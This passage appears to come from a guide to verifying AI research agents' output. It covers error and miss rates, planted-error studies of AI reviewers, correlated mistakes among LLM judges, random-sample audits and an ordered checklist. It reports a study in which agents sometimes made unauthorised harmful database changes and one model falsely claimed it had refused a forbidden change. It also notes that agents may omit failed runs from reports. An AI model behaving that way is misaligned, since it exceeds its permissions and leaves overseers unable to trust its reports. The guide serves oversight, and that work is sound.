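Both quantities depend on the producer. A more careful agent has a lower e, and an agent that mostly makes errors of method has a higher m, as in the earlier comparison of a human team and an agent. The same two checks can therefore leave 1.6% of errors in one agent's work and 20% in another's, so judging the value of an artifact check requires knowing something about who did the work.

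Improving the checks and improving the agent have similar effects. Halving m to 15% reduces the 11.4% to 6.0%, and halving e to 15% reduces it to 5.0%. Halving e also gives the reader 30 more correct results, so time spent on clearer instructions or a better model can be as useful as time spent on checking.

Small error rates add up when a conclusion relies on many results. If a report needs ten accepted results to be right, and each has an independent 11.4% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only about 30%. If the errors have a common cause, the chance that all ten are right is higher, but so is the chance that most of them are wrong.

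### Measuring the two quantities

Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) point out in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* that no shared reliability benchmarks exist for AI in research tasks. A team therefore has to estimate e itself, either from the agent's qualification test or by checking all of the agent's first batch. It can estimate m by planting known errors in finished reports and counting how many the checks find.

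Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The four types of error ranged from subtle to blatant.

Their results show how misleading a single value of m can be. On the astrophysics papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 79.5% of the numerical errors but only 18.2% of the citation errors, such as claims that misrepresented the cited paper. If 30% of an agent's results were wrong, the share of wrong results among those that passed this reviewer would be 8% if all the errors were numerical and 26% if they were all citation errors.

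The choice of reviewer mattered even more. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of all errors and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Tools also helped with particular kinds of error. Anthropic's Claude Code, which could write and run its own checks, caught 91.1% of the numerical errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, retrieved and read the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, where no other reviewer exceeded 26.7%, but it had no such lead in machine learning.

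The worked example also left out false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues measured them on clean copies of the papers and found rates below 10% for most reviewers, with mathematics the main source. If a check wrongly flagged 10% of correct results, the example would have 14 false alarms from the 140 correct results alongside the 42 errors caught, so a quarter of the flags would be false. If only 5% of the 200 results were wrong, the same check would catch seven errors and raise 19 false alarms. Someone checking a good agent's work therefore spends most of the time on mistaken objections and, when tired, may begin to dismiss the real ones.

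Planted errors also reveal what a whole set of checks cannot find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first attempt was useless because the errors were so obvious that the models found nearly all of them. In the final version, some errors were made by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

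The best AI reviewer found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, and no system flagged their absence.

An agent's report can leave out a failed run. Reading the report more carefully may not reveal the omission, so the reader needs a separate list of what the report should contain.

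Neither benchmark establishes what m will be for an agent's real work. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, other AI systems decided which errors the reviewers had found, and the reviewers had the papers but not the researchers' files. Errors that a team plants itself will give a better estimate, particularly if they resemble mistakes its agent has already made.

### What agreement between checkers is worth

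Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and the reader investigates whenever either one objects. An error gets through only if both miss it. The chance of this is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is now the share that each checker misses alone and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. The second term is the extra chance due to their shared weaknesses.

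With independent misses, 4% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% do. If 30% of the agent's results are wrong, the difference looks like this:

| Checkers | Errors missed | Wrong among accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 7.9% |
| Two, correlation 0.6 | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 1.7% |

The second checker still helps when the misses are correlated, but much less than the reader might expect.

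Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

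*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some items were ambiguous enough to divide the human judges too, so not every "error" is a clear mistake. But Kohli found that difficulty alone explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

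*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models and a different task, choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

Both studies convert the average correlation ρ into a number of independent judges with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the panel size.

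| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

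The last column measures how much separate information the panel provides, so a higher number does not guarantee better decisions. The mixed panel of 11 chose the better answer 91.5% of the time by majority vote, but the three leading models alone reached 93.3%. The small models made different mistakes from the leading ones, but they also made many more mistakes.

These correlations may overstate the problem a little, because accurate models will all appear to err together when a benchmark's answer key is wrong. The correlations also cover every judgement the models made, while the formula for two checkers uses the correlation of their misses on wrong results. A correlation of about 0.6 is therefore a reasonable warning for leading models, but a team should test its own checkers on planted errors before relying on a figure.

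Voting is a poor way to use several models when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so a person who looked into the disagreements could have found most of the mistakes.

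Asking models to list errors and then investigating every item makes better use of the differences between them. In the psychology papers, running the same model three times found nothing extra, but combining models from different companies raised the total from 71 errors to 91. Investigating every item can require a lot of reading. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were correct.

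In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared using the same model and a different model as the second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found 64 of the 150 errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96.

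GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The program that counted the errors could also count a comment as correct if it was on the right line but described a different problem, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The evidence favours a reviewer from another company if it is at least as capable. A weaker model added little in this experiment, and the model that wrote the work was the best single reviewer of the code.

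### Auditing a sample

The reader in the worked example has 158 accepted results and does not know that 18 are wrong. To find out, the reader could choose 30 at random and have a person check each one thoroughly, including the method as well as the numbers. On average, this audit would find three or four errors. It would have about a 2% chance of finding none.

An audit that finds no errors gives an upper limit on the error rate. If 10% of the accepted results were wrong, the chance of drawing 30 correct ones would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. After 30 correct results, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 10%. Dividing three by the number of results checked approximates this limit. A limit of 5% takes about 60 results without an error, and a limit of 1% takes about 300. If the audit of 30 finds one error, the limit rises to about 15%.

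The calculation holds only if the sample is random, so it fails if the agent recommends which results to check or the reader picks the most interesting ones. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor misses 20% of errors at random, the limit rises from about 10% to about 12%. If the auditor never notices a particular kind of error, such as an omission, the audit provides no limit on that kind.

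The limit applies to the whole set of results, and the error rate in a small part of the set can be much higher. Suppose that 25 of the 30 audited results were benchmark runs and five were experimental designs. Finding all five designs correct is consistent with an error rate among designs as high as 45%. A team that plans to rely on the designs should audit more of them, even though each takes longer to check than a benchmark run.

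One successful run is also weak evidence about a task that the agent will repeat. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks in a simulated company database and ran each task at least eight times. A script compared the database before and after each run to check for harmful changes that the agent was not authorised to make. No model made such a change on every run of any task.

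In the main development group, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but a single run of one of these caused no damage 80% of the time on average. In a later group, which had only five such combinations, the figure was 57.5%. The most capable model caused damage on one task, in five of 32 runs, so an auditor who watched one run would probably have approved it. Another model said it had refused to make a forbidden change that it had actually made. The auditor should therefore examine the files as well as the agent's account of them.

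Suppose a team audits a random sample of 30 results from March, finds no errors and accepts the rest. The sample supports that decision because any March result could have been in it. If the team then accepts the April results without an audit, it is relying on the agent to be as good in April as it was in March. That is a judgement about the agent, even though the team has only checked its work.

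With an agent, the team can make this assumption reasonable by keeping the model version, tools, instructions and type of task the same. If any of these changes, even without the team noticing, the March sample is only weak evidence about April.

### An order of steps

Automatic checks should come before most of the human ones, so that people don't spend time on a result that a script would have rejected. The main exception is the check of the experimental design, because a person can easily correct the design only before the agent runs the experiment.

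1. Test the agent on old problems of the same kind, and plant errors to measure what the checks miss.
2. Have a person read the design and the agent's instructions before the work starts, and write a list of what the report must contain.
3. Re-run every result whose files exist.
4. Trace the reported numbers to their runs, starting with those that affect the decision.
5. Compare the report with the list, and look for missing runs and missing details of the method.
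6. Give the report and files to a capable model from another company in a new session, and investigate its objections.
7. Have a person audit a random sample of the results that have passed.
8. Have people judge the conclusions, and record which parts they examined.

The amount of checking should depend on how much harm an error would do. An error rate of 11% may be acceptable for choosing the next small experiment, where a mistake wastes a day. People deciding whether to release a system should check every result their decision depends on, because a sample can miss an important error.

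Some events mean that the team has to repeat part of the process.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, tools or instructions change | The test of the agent, the planted errors and the audit sample |
| The agent begins a new type of task or receives a new type of data | The same steps, for that task only |
| Someone edits a file after the re-run | Re-running and tracing for every result that uses the file |
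| The team replaces a checking model or changes its instructions | The planted errors |
| The agent sees the verdict of a check and tries again | A check whose verdicts the agent has not seen |
| The audit finds an error | A search for the same error in all work by that version, and then a new audit sample |

If the audit finds an error and the team rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent it, the other 29 results in the sample only show how the agent performed under the old instructions. The team can still use them to judge the old work, but it needs a new sample of 30 before relying on the limit for new work.
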